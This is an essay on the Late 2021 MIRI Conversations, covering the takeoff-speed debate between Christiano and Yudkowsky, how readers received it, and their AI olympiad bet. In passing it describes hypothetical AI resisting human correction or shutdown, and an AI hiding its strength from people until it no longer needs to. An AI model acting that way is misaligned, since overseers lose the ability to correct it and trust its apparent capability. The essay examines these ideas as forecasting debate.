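# How the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations were received and how their forecasts have held up

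## What the conversations were and what was in dispute

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are a series of written debates about advanced artificial intelligence. About a dozen researchers held them in the autumn of 2021, mostly in chatrooms and partly by email and shared document. Their host was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, known for its pessimism about whether people can keep very capable AI under control. The debates were mostly about how hard it is to align such an AI, meaning to get it to pursue what its makers intend, and how suddenly it would arrive.

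Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, took part in nearly every session, and in much of the series other people try to work out exactly where they disagree with him. His MIRI colleague Nate Soares moderated the early sessions and argued in some of the later ones. The other main participants, with affiliations as given in the forum edition of the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, were Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Richard Ngo, who had moved to OpenAI by the time the logs came out. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a funder of AI safety work, and a few others joined for parts.

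Ngo and Yudkowsky began their discussion on 5 September 2021, according to MIRI's index of the series. Christiano joined on 14 September, and his last exchange with Yudkowsky ran until 27 November. MIRI started publishing the logs that November and released the last of them on 28 February 2022, two days before a public question session. In *2021 MIRI Conversations*, Bensinger credits himself with the editing and Matthew Graves with much of the formatting. MIRI describes the transcripts as "deliberately highly unedited and raw", because it wanted readers to see the disagreements unfiltered. The editors fixed typos, added paragraph breaks and moved some messages, but left in the digressions and flashes of temper.

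The participants use several terms that need defining. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive work. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A timeline is a forecast of when either will arrive. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to far exceeding human ability. In a continuous takeoff, mostly called "slow" or "soft" in the logs, each new level of ability follows a slightly weaker one that was already useful. In a discontinuous takeoff, mostly called "fast" or "hard", ability jumps suddenly in a way that earlier trends did not show. A crux is a point that would change someone's wider view if they changed their mind about it.

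### The alignment dispute

Yudkowsky expected that once one group could build AGI, others would follow within about three months to two years, and that a single careless group would be enough to end the world. He argued that the first group would therefore have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a lethal system. To plan such an act, an AI must search through possible futures and find ways around obstacles, including human attempts to correct it or switch it off. In his view, training selects for this ability without fixing the goals behind it, and survival and power are useful for most goals. An AI strong enough to end the danger would therefore be lethal by default. Ngo doubted that the ability and the danger were so closely linked. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), he expected AI to surpass people at theorem-proving,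 programming and many kinds of scientific research while still far from general intelligence, so it could help with alignment first. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends. He objected to the idea of such a system designing nanomachinery, because he thought only that kind of work could change the world's course, and he compared a safely weak system that does world-saving work to "nonwet water". In MIRI's *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), Shah agreed that planning around obstacles is the frightening part, but he saw a real chance that partial safeguards, such as having an AI propose plans for people to carry out, would keep working up to the level of capability a pivotal act needs. He also saw some chance that the AI's goals would turn out good enough without much effort, and he expected some coordination against the riskiest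 projects.

### Christiano's case for a continuous takeoff

The takeoff dispute began before the conversations. Yudkowsky had argued for a sudden takeoff against the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, and Christiano argued for a gradual one in a 2018 essay. On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky went through that essay passage by passage in the chat, and the two then argued live until past midnight.

Christiano's basic argument is that a worse version of any valuable thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so it usually comes first. He argues that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still be very valuable, so it would already be changing the world when the better one arrived. Developers would also have a financial incentive to build the weaker system first. If a system that could take over the world costs some sum to train, then half a year earlier somebody could have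 spent half that sum on a system that merely transforms industries, and collected the profits. Christiano thinks most technologies, from ships to computers, have developed this way, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

To make the claim checkable he tied it to world output, the total value of what the world economy produces. His prediction, as the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) quotes it in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, is that there will be a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He adds that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling. If output doubles in *T* years, the yearly growth rate is 2^(1/*T*) − 1, which gives these figures:

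| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly today's pace) | about 3% |
| 8 years | about 9% |
| 4 years | about 19% |
| 2 years | about 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Christiano expected the world economy to grow at around 19% a year for several years before it grew 100% in a single year. On the opposing view, annual growth could go from 3% to 100% or more with little in between. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

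Even a takeoff that passes the test would be very fast by ordinary standards. The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a simple case in which AI can replace human labour perfectly, so total output is AI output plus human output. Suppose AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output equals human output, because over the next year AI output grows from one unit to three and the total from two to four. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced only about 1% of what humans did. Over those four years, total output rose from roughly one unit to two, and ordinary growth in human output makes the increase slightly more than a doubling. The test therefore narrowly favours Christiano, even though AI grows from about 1% of the economy to half of it in four years. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year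 doubling would begin when AI output was an eighth of human output, with no four-year doubling before it, and Christiano would have lost.

### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

Yudkowsky argued that even if some measure of the technology improved smoothly, the technology's effects might not. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes everything, even though the rate of progress is the same.

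Yudkowsky's main example is the step from chimpanzees to humans. By Alexander's account, this step roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, as did the earlier step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees. The earlier step made little difference to the world, but the later one led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. Natural selection had shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains could also build nuclear plants. Yudkowsky infers that some designs for minds master a great many fields at once, and that they can be close to designs that master few. Alexander, half in jest, uses the example to estimate a timescale for AI. The seven million years between chimpanzees and humans are about the same fraction of the 500 million years since the Cambrian as one year is of the history of AI since 1955. He calls the comparison forced. But a one-year gap between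 chimp-level and human-level AI would leave no time for a four-year doubling of the economy, because a chimp-level AI would not double it.

Yudkowsky also pointed to inventions that do little until someone finds the missing idea. The Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that flew at all, rather than enlarging one that almost flew. No cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions appeared a year before it. He counted AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, as a recent example from AI. He thought the AI system that matters would probably come from a similar discovery, and that making GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, larger would not be enough to produce it.

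Self-improvement could make the jump even sharper. An AI good enough at AI research would build a better AI, which would build a better one, and so on. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear pile. If each fission triggers 0.999 further fissions on average, the reaction dies out, but in a nearly identical pile with an average of 1.001, it grows without limit.

Regulation could also limit how well economic growth, Christiano's yardstick, tracks AI progress. Even if weaker AIs could drive cars, design vaccines and build houses, governments would take years to approve the cars, vaccines were already quick to design but slow to approve in 2021, and the law prevents house building in many places. Early AI might therefore be impressive in the laboratory but hardly visible in the economic figures, while an AI trying to take over would not wait for legal approval. Alexander adds that the figures could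 also stay flat because an AI that expects people to shut it down if they see its full strength has reason to hide that strength until it no longer needs to. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near its usual rate until the world ended.

### How Christiano replied

Christiano agreed that the chimpanzee example was the best argument against him. He argued that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and that a talent for science would have done little for either in chimpanzees, so simple changes that would have made them far better at it went unused. Once such skills helped with survival and reproduction, progress looked sudden. Alexander compares evolution here to a firm that makes excellent products for years without a sales department and then opens one. Christiano thought AI was different because companies optimise for usefulness all along. If a simple change makes a product ten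 times better, somebody will make it early, leaving no large store of easy gains for one lucky group to find.

Ngo added that chimpanzees had no accumulating culture in which a knack for learning technology would be useful, whereas AIs train on human language and culture from the start, so later systems have no similar sudden gain to make. Yudkowsky granted that deliberate optimisation for generality should change the shape of the curve somewhat, but he did not think this meant the curve would be smooth. He argued that human evolution still proves that a small change in design can bring a very large change in scope, and that Christiano had explained away the one relevant observation and then gone back to assuming smoothness as the default.

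Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to identifying their disagreement when they discussed inventions. Christiano said that big jumps happen in small, neglected fields, and become rare as a field turns into an industry where many people compete and the easy gains are gone. Computer Go had been such a field, with most programs written by individuals or tiny teams until DeepMind arrived with a large one. After working through the ratings in the chat, he estimated that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, was perhaps ten years ahead of the earlier trend. But he expected investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars before the critical period, which would leave little room for that kind of surprise. Yudkowsky answered that the decisive prototype may come from outside the areas that receive most of the money, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did in transport.

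Christiano expected AI self-improvement to be gradual, like other progress. He argued that before an AI is great at improving AI, there will be one that is mediocre at it, so research might first double its speed over a year, then over six months, then over three. He also found it hard to believe that every government would use regulation to block factories, robots and solar panels at the same time.

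### Slow takeoff and late AGI

The word "slow" has caused a lot of confusion. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies such forecasts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, used it for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries. Bostrom called a takeoff of months or years "moderate", which includes Christiano's four-year doubling followed by a one-year doubling. The essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that Christiano's continuous takeoff is still much faster than under any mainstream view.

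"Slow takeoff" described the speed of a takeoff, not its starting date. Someone can consistently expect a continuous takeoff that begins next year, or a sudden one in 2080. Christiano even argued that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because AI would be transforming the world well before superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky thought this phrasing was misleading. He said that the date at which superintelligence becomes possible was also in dispute, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually place AI's large effects further from the present.

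In practice Christiano and Yudkowsky differed on both questions. According to MIRI's summary, Christiano expected present methods to scale steadily "over the coming decades", while Yudkowsky held that nobody can say how far off AGI is. This made their disagreement awkward to test. Christiano pressed for predictions that could be checked before the end of the world, since otherwise Yudkowsky could claim every surprise as a point in his favour. Yudkowsky replied that his confident views concerned what happens after AI passes the critical threshold, and that his model ruled out little before then. They considered betting on whether world output would grow by 10% in some year. Yudkowsky said such growth, if AI was clearly the cause, would sound much more like Christiano's future than his own. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could not win this bet before the end of the world. They eventually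 found a nearer question on which their probabilities differed: whether an AI would soon win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

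## How readers and participants judged the conversations

The finished series runs to 198,846 words by the count on LessWrong, the forum that hosted the logs, which is more than thirteen hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Participants spend much of it trying to work out what the others mean. When MIRI opened a page for questions at the end of February 2022, one commenter thanked the participants for arguing in public, compared the length to a novel's and asked whether anyone planned to invest heavily in summaries. Another was thinking about turning the logs into a small book and wanted to compress the long stretches where Christiano and Yudkowsky look for a bet. Bensinger, who had edited the series, preferred partial summaries that cover their material in depth and include the summariser's own objections and changes of mind. Shah and Scott Alexander both wrote summaries of roughly that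 kind.

### What the summaries made of the debates

Shah, who later joined the discussions himself, sent Yudkowsky and Ngo a draft summary of the first debate in November 2021 so that they could check it. He remarked that conversations are much harder to summarise accurately than papers. The final version, published in January in Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #171* (2022), summarises the alignment debate as numbered claims and replies. Shah's main complaint is that the debate spent too little time on whether an AI too weak to be dangerous could still do useful alignment research, which he saw as a major crux. Ngo had suggested that it could, and Yudkowsky had denied it. Shah expects the shallow rules of thumb inside AI systems to deepen gradually. He thinks Yudkowsky expects a sharper change in kind, from a collection of such rules to real planning.

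Shah thought that Christiano and Yudkowsky were "mostly talking past each other" about takeoff. He gave up on following the exchange and listed five ideas behind the discontinuous view and four behind the continuous one. The first list includes the idea that a machine with 19 of its 20 parts does nothing until the last part arrives, and the second includes the idea that a measure tends to improve smoothly when many people are working hard to improve it. Shah found that he believed all nine to some extent, and he doubted that either man would strongly reject any of them. If both sides can accept every general principle, they must disagree about which principles matter most for AI, and further examples from the history of technology will not settle that. Shah supposed that they had not yet stated the claims that divided them.

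An entrant in a UC Berkeley competition for distilling alignment writing reached a similar view of a later conversation on technology forecasting, writing that the participants "tended to speak past each other". They had tested gradualism on startups and individual people as well as inventions. Yudkowsky brought up Steve Jobs, who could offer a successor almost any sum and still found nobody who matched his taste. Yudkowsky argued that because human brains are nearly alike, gradualism should hold for human ability if it held anywhere, and that it doesn't. Christiano replied that smoothness across people was not the kind of smoothness his argument relied on.

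Nate Soares noticed at the end of that conversation that neither camp could reason well with the other's model. Yudkowsky and Bensinger made bad predictions about Jobs when they tried to reason as gradualists, and Christiano and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy made bad predictions about materials startups when they tried to assume that the world is full of valuable undiscovered secrets. The Berkeley entrant worried that if the field cannot say what it would mean to live in Christiano's world rather than Yudkowsky's, it will not know what to learn from new developments. A footnote proposes a drinking game with a shot for every disagreement that comes down to hard-to-verbalise views about the nature of intelligence.

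Alexander was more willing to name a winner. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he said Christiano had convinced him not to give the comparison with chimpanzees much weight. He also noted that Yudkowsky wanted people to stop reasoning by analogy and think about how AI works inside, yet kept returning to the chimpanzees himself. Alexander thought neither man entirely avoided "reference class tennis", in which people trade analogies: AI will be slow because the Industrial Revolution was slow, or fast because the atomic bomb was fast. On self-improvement, he again leaned towards Christiano. He bet that in some laboratories interns do much of the work and a brilliant professor solves the problems they can't. He concluded that a mind can do two thirds of a research job without being able to do all of it. Yudkowsky's view requires a large gap at that point, and Alexander saw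 no evidence for one. He found the live chat "kind of disappointing" because both men were on their best behaviour.

Alexander's verdict is "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, gave Christiano's four-year-doubling claim a 69% chance, a figure that had fallen by about 4% after the debate. In a survey by a reader named Rafael Harth, on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median moved from 5 to 7. Alexander calls these results similar. Both moved towards Yudkowsky, but a median of 7 is well on his side of the scale, so the survey does not support the "Paul absolutely" half of the verdict. Alexander does not say how many people responded, and people who answer such a survey are unlikely to be typical readers. The two figures show at most that the audience moved somewhat towards Yudkowsky.

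Some of the sharpest arguments were in the comments. Matthew Barnett showed that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard measure of how well a program predicts text. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have used that measure to predict which abilities would appear at which score. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that pointing to a smooth line after the abilities had jumped was a shell game. Christiano called this "totally bogus" and offered to forecast jobs, revenue or any benchmark then in use. He said Yudkowsky should propose other measures if he disliked those.

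### The dispute over mainlines

Yudkowsky, Ngo, Christiano, Soares and Shah agreed to take questions, mainly on 2 March 2022. The longest exchange grew out of a remark by Ngo, who thought further debate with Yudkowsky would keep running into the same underlying differences over how far to trust abstract principles. He suggested it would be more productive to inhabit Yudkowsky's worldview deeply enough to rederive its conclusions.

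The LessWrong user Vaniver then asked why Yudkowsky seemed to speak from one coherent picture of the world. The other participants seemed to offer statements that were merely "not absurd" instead of describing their own mainline, meaning a forecaster's leading concrete story of the future. Vaniver suggested that they might have such pictures but be worse at conveying them, that they might think differently, or that Yudkowsky's coherence might be an illusion that came from applying narrow models with great confidence.

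Christiano replied that he did have a complete view, consisting of a broad spread of probabilities over many futures. He thought it answered more questions than Yudkowsky's, for which the answer was often "the future is hard to predict". He distrusted neat stories that fit everything, because they seldom work except in hindsight. In his opinion, he and Yudkowsky differed moderately in how they thought and a great deal in how they communicated.

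Christiano also guessed at why their arguments stalled. Yudkowsky believes in strong regularities that hold across nearly all possible futures. When somebody describes a hopeful future, he looks for a feature that breaks one of these regularities and calls it improbable. The other person sees the scenario as only one of many, all of them unlikely in their details. Asking both sides for their mainline scenario doesn't help, because someone who expects a spread of individually unlikely futures has no single story to present. I think this explains the failed exchanges better than any other comment in the session, though Christiano called it rambling speculation.

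Shah objected more bluntly to "talk about the mainline", which sounded to him like an instruction to keep one hypothesis and drop the rest. He understands ideal reasoning as keeping a list of hypotheses and updating all of them on the evidence. When he says something may happen, he means he assigns it a meaningful probability, and no later step in his reasoning reduces a 5% chance to zero. He thought keeping one hypothesis works for predicting whether rain will wet the pavement, but saw no reason to expect it to work for something as uncertain as the future of AI.

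Soares answered that Shah had misread the criticism. He said people often reason about many possibilities at once by describing their properties, and then lose track of which properties exclude each other. For example, someone who claims to be imagining a number that is both even and odd cannot defend the claim by showing that 14 is even and 7 is odd; they have to produce one number that is both. In Soares's view, almost nobody visibly tries to describe a single future in which AGI goes well and all the assumed properties hold together. He asked Shah to describe one such future to Yudkowsky in full detail the next time they talked.

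John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, compared this to a routine check in mathematical modelling. Before deriving anything from a set of conditions, a modeller looks for one example that satisfies them all. Such an example shows that the conditions are consistent and what they leave open. A mainline can serve the same purpose without being likely. Similarly, Vaniver disbelieved Arrow's theorem, which proves that no ranked voting rule can meet a certain short list of fairness conditions, until a comment made it necessary to write out a whole voting rule. Vaniver then found that the conditions could not all be met.

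Shah agreed that the check was very useful, but said he would never have called it a mainline prediction. Vaniver then defined a mainline as the hypothesis with more weight than any other, even if that weight is well under half. Shah said that by this definition he had sometimes been speaking from his mainline, and that whenever he described whole futures he had been drawing on his ten or so leading hypotheses. Part of the disagreement was therefore about the word "mainline", but the definition did not resolve Soares's charge that hopeful futures contain hidden contradictions.

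### Does multiplying probabilities favour optimists?

Yudkowsky had made a general version of this charge in his dialogue with Shah. He argued that any consistent story about underlying mechanisms will give a less optimistic forecast than "freely combining surface desiderata", or listing the features one would like a solution to have without checking that they fit together. Shah replied that if he freely combined the most optimistic features, he would put the chance of catastrophe near zero, and his actual estimate was far higher. Vaniver thought that even one unchecked feature could lead someone to believe the chance of doom was 5% when it was really 100%.

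Shah described what he took himself to be doing. He estimates the probability of each feature of the world that a proposal needs and, when he lacks time to study how they interact, treats them as independent and multiplies. He and Vaniver tested this on whole numbers:

| Property | Estimate from multiplying | True share of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Even and odd | 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% | 0% |
| Even and divisible by 4 | 1/2 × 1/4 = 12.5% | 25% |

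Vaniver supplied the first case, where multiplying gives too high an answer, and Shah the second, where it gives too low a one. The exact rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(A, B),

where the covariance, the last term, is positive if the two features tend to occur together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. It is −25% in the first row and +12.5% in the second. Shah concluded that the error has no fixed direction, and that its sign depends on how the features are related.

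Vaniver objected that an added condition can only shrink the set of solutions. That is true, but it does not show that multiplying gives answers that are too high, because multiplying by a probability already shrinks the estimate. If two features each have a 10% chance, the product is 1%, while the true chance of both can be anywhere from 0% to 10%, so the estimate can be too low by up to 9 percentage points but too high by at most 1.

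Vaniver's better argument is about search. People looking for a solution consider many candidates, and an error that is harmless in one estimate can grow with each new candidate. Somebody who thinks a quarter of all numbers are both even and odd, and who treats each number as an independent chance, will put the chance of finding one among ten numbers at 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, though no such number exists. Shah accepted that searching this way produces systematic errors, but denied that he did it. He gave the example of ten alignment schemes that all depend on the same feature of the world, which has a 10% chance of being real. Treating them as independent gives a 65% chance that at least one works, when the real chance is at most 10%.

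Vaniver cited an analysis of cultured meat in which some of the projected improvements require bigger bioreactors and others require smaller ones, so a plan that assumes all of them contradicts itself. Shah agreed that his method would miss such a conflict if he did not know about it, but he countered with OpenAI Five, a system that plays the team video game Dota 2. People had thought that a winning program would need planning at several levels, teamwork, an understanding of causes, and ways to cope with hidden information and an enormous number of possible moves. An algorithm with all of these seemed very improbable, and Shah said that even OpenAI had expected to need a special method for planning at several levels. A standard learning algorithm turned out to be enough, with some shaping of the rewards and random variation in the training environment, so getting all of these abilities at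 once was far easier than separate estimates had suggested.

Shah has the stronger mathematical argument, since nothing in the arithmetic favours optimists. But the cultured meat case shows how the arithmetic can mislead someone searching for a plan. Whether alignment plans resemble cultured meat or OpenAI Five depends on facts about AI, which can't be learned from number puzzles.

### Words with more than one meaning

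Like "mainline", the term "corrigibility" confused some readers. It means, roughly, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. One reader finished the dialogues less sure of the word's meaning than before and asked what a corrigible AI would do. The answers differed. In Yudkowsky's sense, as one commenter explained it, a corrigible AI that makes paperclips keeps making them until somebody tries to turn it off, and then does not resist. Some researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI meant an AI that obeys while it is uncertain about its own goals. For Christiano, a corrigible AI is also honest and helpful, and tries to make sure that any AI it builds will defer to people as it does. Another reader was dismayed that experts seemed to be talking past each other about such a central term.

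The term "pivotal act" had a similar problem. Shah used it for anything that ends the period of acute danger. His own plan was to find a cheap way of aligning AI, have everyone use it, and rely on regulation to deal with those who didn't. He expected Yudkowsky to accept this as a pivotal act but object that nobody would find the cheap method in time. People who had learned the term from Yudkowsky often looked instead for one dramatic move, such as melting every advanced computer chip. When they didn't find one in Shah's plan, they concluded that the plan ended in everyone's death. One commenter also raised a substantive disagreement about whether many well-behaved AIs could defend the world against a single hostile one from a secret laboratory. Shah agreed that this mattered, but it mattered less to him than whether highly capable AI is extremely difficult to align.

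### What the format achieved

Position papers might have hidden these misunderstandings, because each author could have defined the terms to suit their own argument. In the raw logs, readers could see where an exchange went wrong and ask about it. The best example is a question about the crux that Shah had missed in the first debate. A reader did not see why AI that helps with alignment research must be dangerous, and asked whether people could state part of the problem as a theorem and give it to a program that only proves theorems.

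Yudkowsky answered that if humans could state such a theorem, they would be much closer to survival than they are. Soares explained why by treating an AI as a function that takes in a description of which actions lead to which outcomes and returns an action. A theorem saying that some function always picks the best action is easy to satisfy but useless, since "pick the best" is already such a function. Requiring a good enough action with limited computing power is harder, but most of the work is in supplying the description, which means modelling the world at a workable level of detail, calculating what follows from each action and judging how good the results are. Anyone who could write all that down would have nearly solved alignment already and would hardly need the theorem-prover. The reader thanked Soares and gave up that line of thought as unproductive. The argument counts against theorem-provers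 as a shortcut, but it applies much less to AI systems that help researchers in more ordinary ways, which was the possibility that interested Shah.

The session also revealed agreement that the debates had tended to obscure. Somebody asked what happens if an alignment method works on weaker systems and then fails on stronger ones. Christiano, who was regarded as an optimist, thought the most likely result was a universe with little connection to anything people care about, although he saw a fair chance that AI would leave humanity a tiny share of it. Shah gave a 65% chance that the failure would be complete and a 30% chance that much of what people wanted would survive but something would still go wrong. Both were more hopeful because they thought such failures were less likely, a difference Shah traced mainly to views about how intelligence works. He thought disagreements about the competence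 of governments and companies mattered far less.

When a commenter asked what the discussions had been for, Shah said that he wanted to acquire other people's underlying models, not to settle the probability of doom. He said that a new model he actually believed would have been worth more than the rest of his year's work, and that believing Yudkowsky's would have changed all his research, since it implies that the research is useless. He had not expected to be converted, and he wasn't. But he was confident that he would now do much better at an ideological Turing test for Yudkowsky's position, which means stating it well enough to pass for someone who holds it. That would be a real gain, but nobody ran the test, and Shah admitted that he is bad at noticing his own changes of mind and could not easily give examples.

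Other readers were less satisfied with how the arguments went. A reader's wiki page on the MIRI conversations describes one of the Ngo dialogues as jumping between many topics, some about AI and some about how to reason about AI. Another reader thought that Yudkowsky was basically right but argued his case poorly, and that Ngo was patient with him. In a later discussion under the first dialogue, a commenter suspected that the field fails to keep track of Yudkowsky's arguments because many people's jobs and funding depend on those arguments being false. Someone in the same discussion wished that people would argue about what to do next, at a more practical level than the dialogues had reached.

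## The bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Contestants sit two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. A full solution earns seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Roughly one contestant in twelve wins gold. Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on the IMO in November 2021 because they had found almost nothing else on which their near-term forecasts clearly differed.

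At first, Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold in 2024 at about 1%, and soon afterwards he put the chance of gold by the end of 2025 at less than 4%. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised by a run of shocking headlines about theorem-proving in 2023, followed by olympiad gold in 2024. He doubted that anyone could reliably rule out an advance more than about two years ahead. When a commenter mentioned that Metaculus forecasters gave gold by 2025 about an 8% chance, Yudkowsky doubled their figure and said his own was at least 16%.

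Christiano then went through ten past papers and found that gold was easier than he remembered, because in several years four complete solutions were enough. He could imagine a very impressive theorem-prover winning gold on two of the ten papers, and thought gold was tough but possible on four more. He raised his forecast to 8%. In February 2022 he published the terms in a post called *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet covers the contests from 2022 to 2025 and requires the AI to be built before the contest it is tested on. Yudkowsky did not revise his number, so Christiano treated it as exactly 16%.

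Christiano also made a forecast that he thought captured his view better. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the "single hardest problem" in any of those years. To avoid arguments afterwards, he defined this as problem 6, unless problem 6 is geometry, or problem 3 is combinatorics (counting and arranging things) and problem 6 is algebra. In those two cases it is problem 3. He expected automatic methods to work on geometry, while hard combinatorics problems tend to need an idea specific to the problem.

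In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky complained about how the bet had come about, stressing that he had already named several outcomes he thought likelier in Christiano's world than in his own, including fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, and somebody spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano answered that he did not expect many such programmers, and that he expected a $10 trillion training run only after humanity had faced the alignment problem. He suggested milder versions, such as training runs costing $1 billion. Yudkowsky's complaint has some force, because the two men never agreed on a bet that could embarrass him as the olympiad bet could embarrass Christiano. Christiano said they had looked for one and found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

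### What the bet was worth

Christiano proposed to score the bet in bits of credit. A forecaster earns one bit by having given the actual outcome twice the probability that the rival gave it. The two possible results were therefore worth:

- if an AI won gold, log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky
- if no AI did, log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13, or about an eighth of a bit, to Christiano.

Christiano would have needed about eight wins of this kind to cancel one of Yudkowsky's. This imbalance is fair because both men thought gold unlikely, but it also means neither could expect to learn much from the bet. Yudkowsky could expect to gain an average of 0.05 bits by his own forecast, and Christiano 0.04 bits by his.

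A commenter translated the score into play money. If each man starts with 1,000 units, Christiano stakes 333 and Yudkowsky stakes 37. If Yudkowsky wins, he ends up with twice as much as Christiano, but if Christiano wins, he ends up only about 8% ahead.

Christiano also wrote down in advance how gold would change his mind about AI in general. He said it might move his probability of a discontinuous takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Dividing the new odds by the old ones shows how strong he thought the evidence would be:

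| Claim | Before | After | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuous takeoff | 30% (odds 3 to 7) | 50% (odds 1 to 1) | 7/3 ≈ 2.3 |
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% (odds 1 to 3) | 40% (odds 2 to 3) | 2 |

The first ratio means he thought gold was about 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for a discontinuous takeoff as in any other. Given his overall 8%, that implies a chance of roughly 13% in the first kind of world and 6% in the second. By the same arithmetic, four years without gold should have lowered his 30% only to about 28%. His reason for the larger update was that early gold would suggest that the pace of AI depends more on engineering effort and what people choose to work on than on slow, smooth scaling of machine learning.

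He said a bronze or silver medal would not change his view, because he thought those much more likely. If an AI could win gold in only some years and could not solve the hardest problems, his view would shift in the same direction, but somewhat less.

### The outcome

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two of the company's systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad. They scored 28 points, one short of gold. Even a gold score would not have settled the bet, because the systems took up to three days on some problems, far beyond the contest's time limit.

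Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained how he would judge an AI's result in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the prediction site Manifold. The AI had to exist before 15 July and finish each day's problems within four and a half hours. It could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal one, and it could draft any number of them, but it had to choose one to submit. There would be no partial credit. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, but the company could not adjust its system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best. Shortly before the contest, the market's probability of gold was 45%.

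That July, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved problems 1 to 5 for 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. According to the announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Three former medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the score. Two days later, Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that Google DeepMind's model had earned the same score on the same five problems, also within the time limit. The olympiad's own coordinators graded its solutions.

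The mathematician Terence Tao urged caution about such results. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes him at length pointing out that a team of students could do far better if they had more time, pooled their work, or let their team leader submit only the best attempt. He declined to comment on any result whose method the company had not disclosed beforehand. His caution is a good reason not to rank the models against the students, but it matters less for the bet, since Christiano's terms allowed a system to choose among its own drafts. However, the coordinators checked Google's answers and not the system that produced them, so the claim that both companies kept to the other terms rests on the companies' word.

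The market jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. A commenter under Christiano's original post later reported that the market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming", which meant Yudkowsky had won his bit. Nobody in that thread reports whether Christiano made the updates he had promised. By his own terms they should have been smaller than the full amounts, because AI reached gold in one year out of four and did not solve the hardest problem.

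He explained the forecast most fully in a comment he wrote before the contest. He thought he had made the classic mistake of overestimating how hard a task is because it belongs to one's own field, and that wanting to stay consistent with his first guesses had kept his final number down. But he did not think this was the main cause. He wrote that public progress in AI mathematics had been "near the 90th percentile of what I expected".

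### Whether the 4% forecast failed too

The separate forecast about the hardest problem held up, though in 2024 that depended on the wording of the rule. *Mathematical Formalized Problem Solving and Theorem Proving in Different Fields* (2024) classifies that year's problem 6 as algebra. AlphaProof solved it, and *ImProver 2* (2026) reprints the proof. DeepMind's systems failed on only two problems, 3 and 5, both in combinatorics. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives the problem types for 2025.

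| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 3 | Combinatorics, unsolved | Number theory, solved |
| Problem 6 | Algebra, solved | Combinatorics, unsolved |
| "Hardest problem" under the rule | Problem 3 | Problem 6 |
| Did an AI solve it? | No | No |

Problem 6 was the hardest of 2024 by human standards, and only five contestants solved it. Christiano had said he would rather pick the hardest problem after seeing the paper. AlphaProof might then have beaten his forecast, unless the time limit disqualified it. The rule selected problem 3 instead. It reflected his belief that machines would have more trouble with hard combinatorics than with hard algebra, as they did in 2024, so the result was not a lucky technicality.

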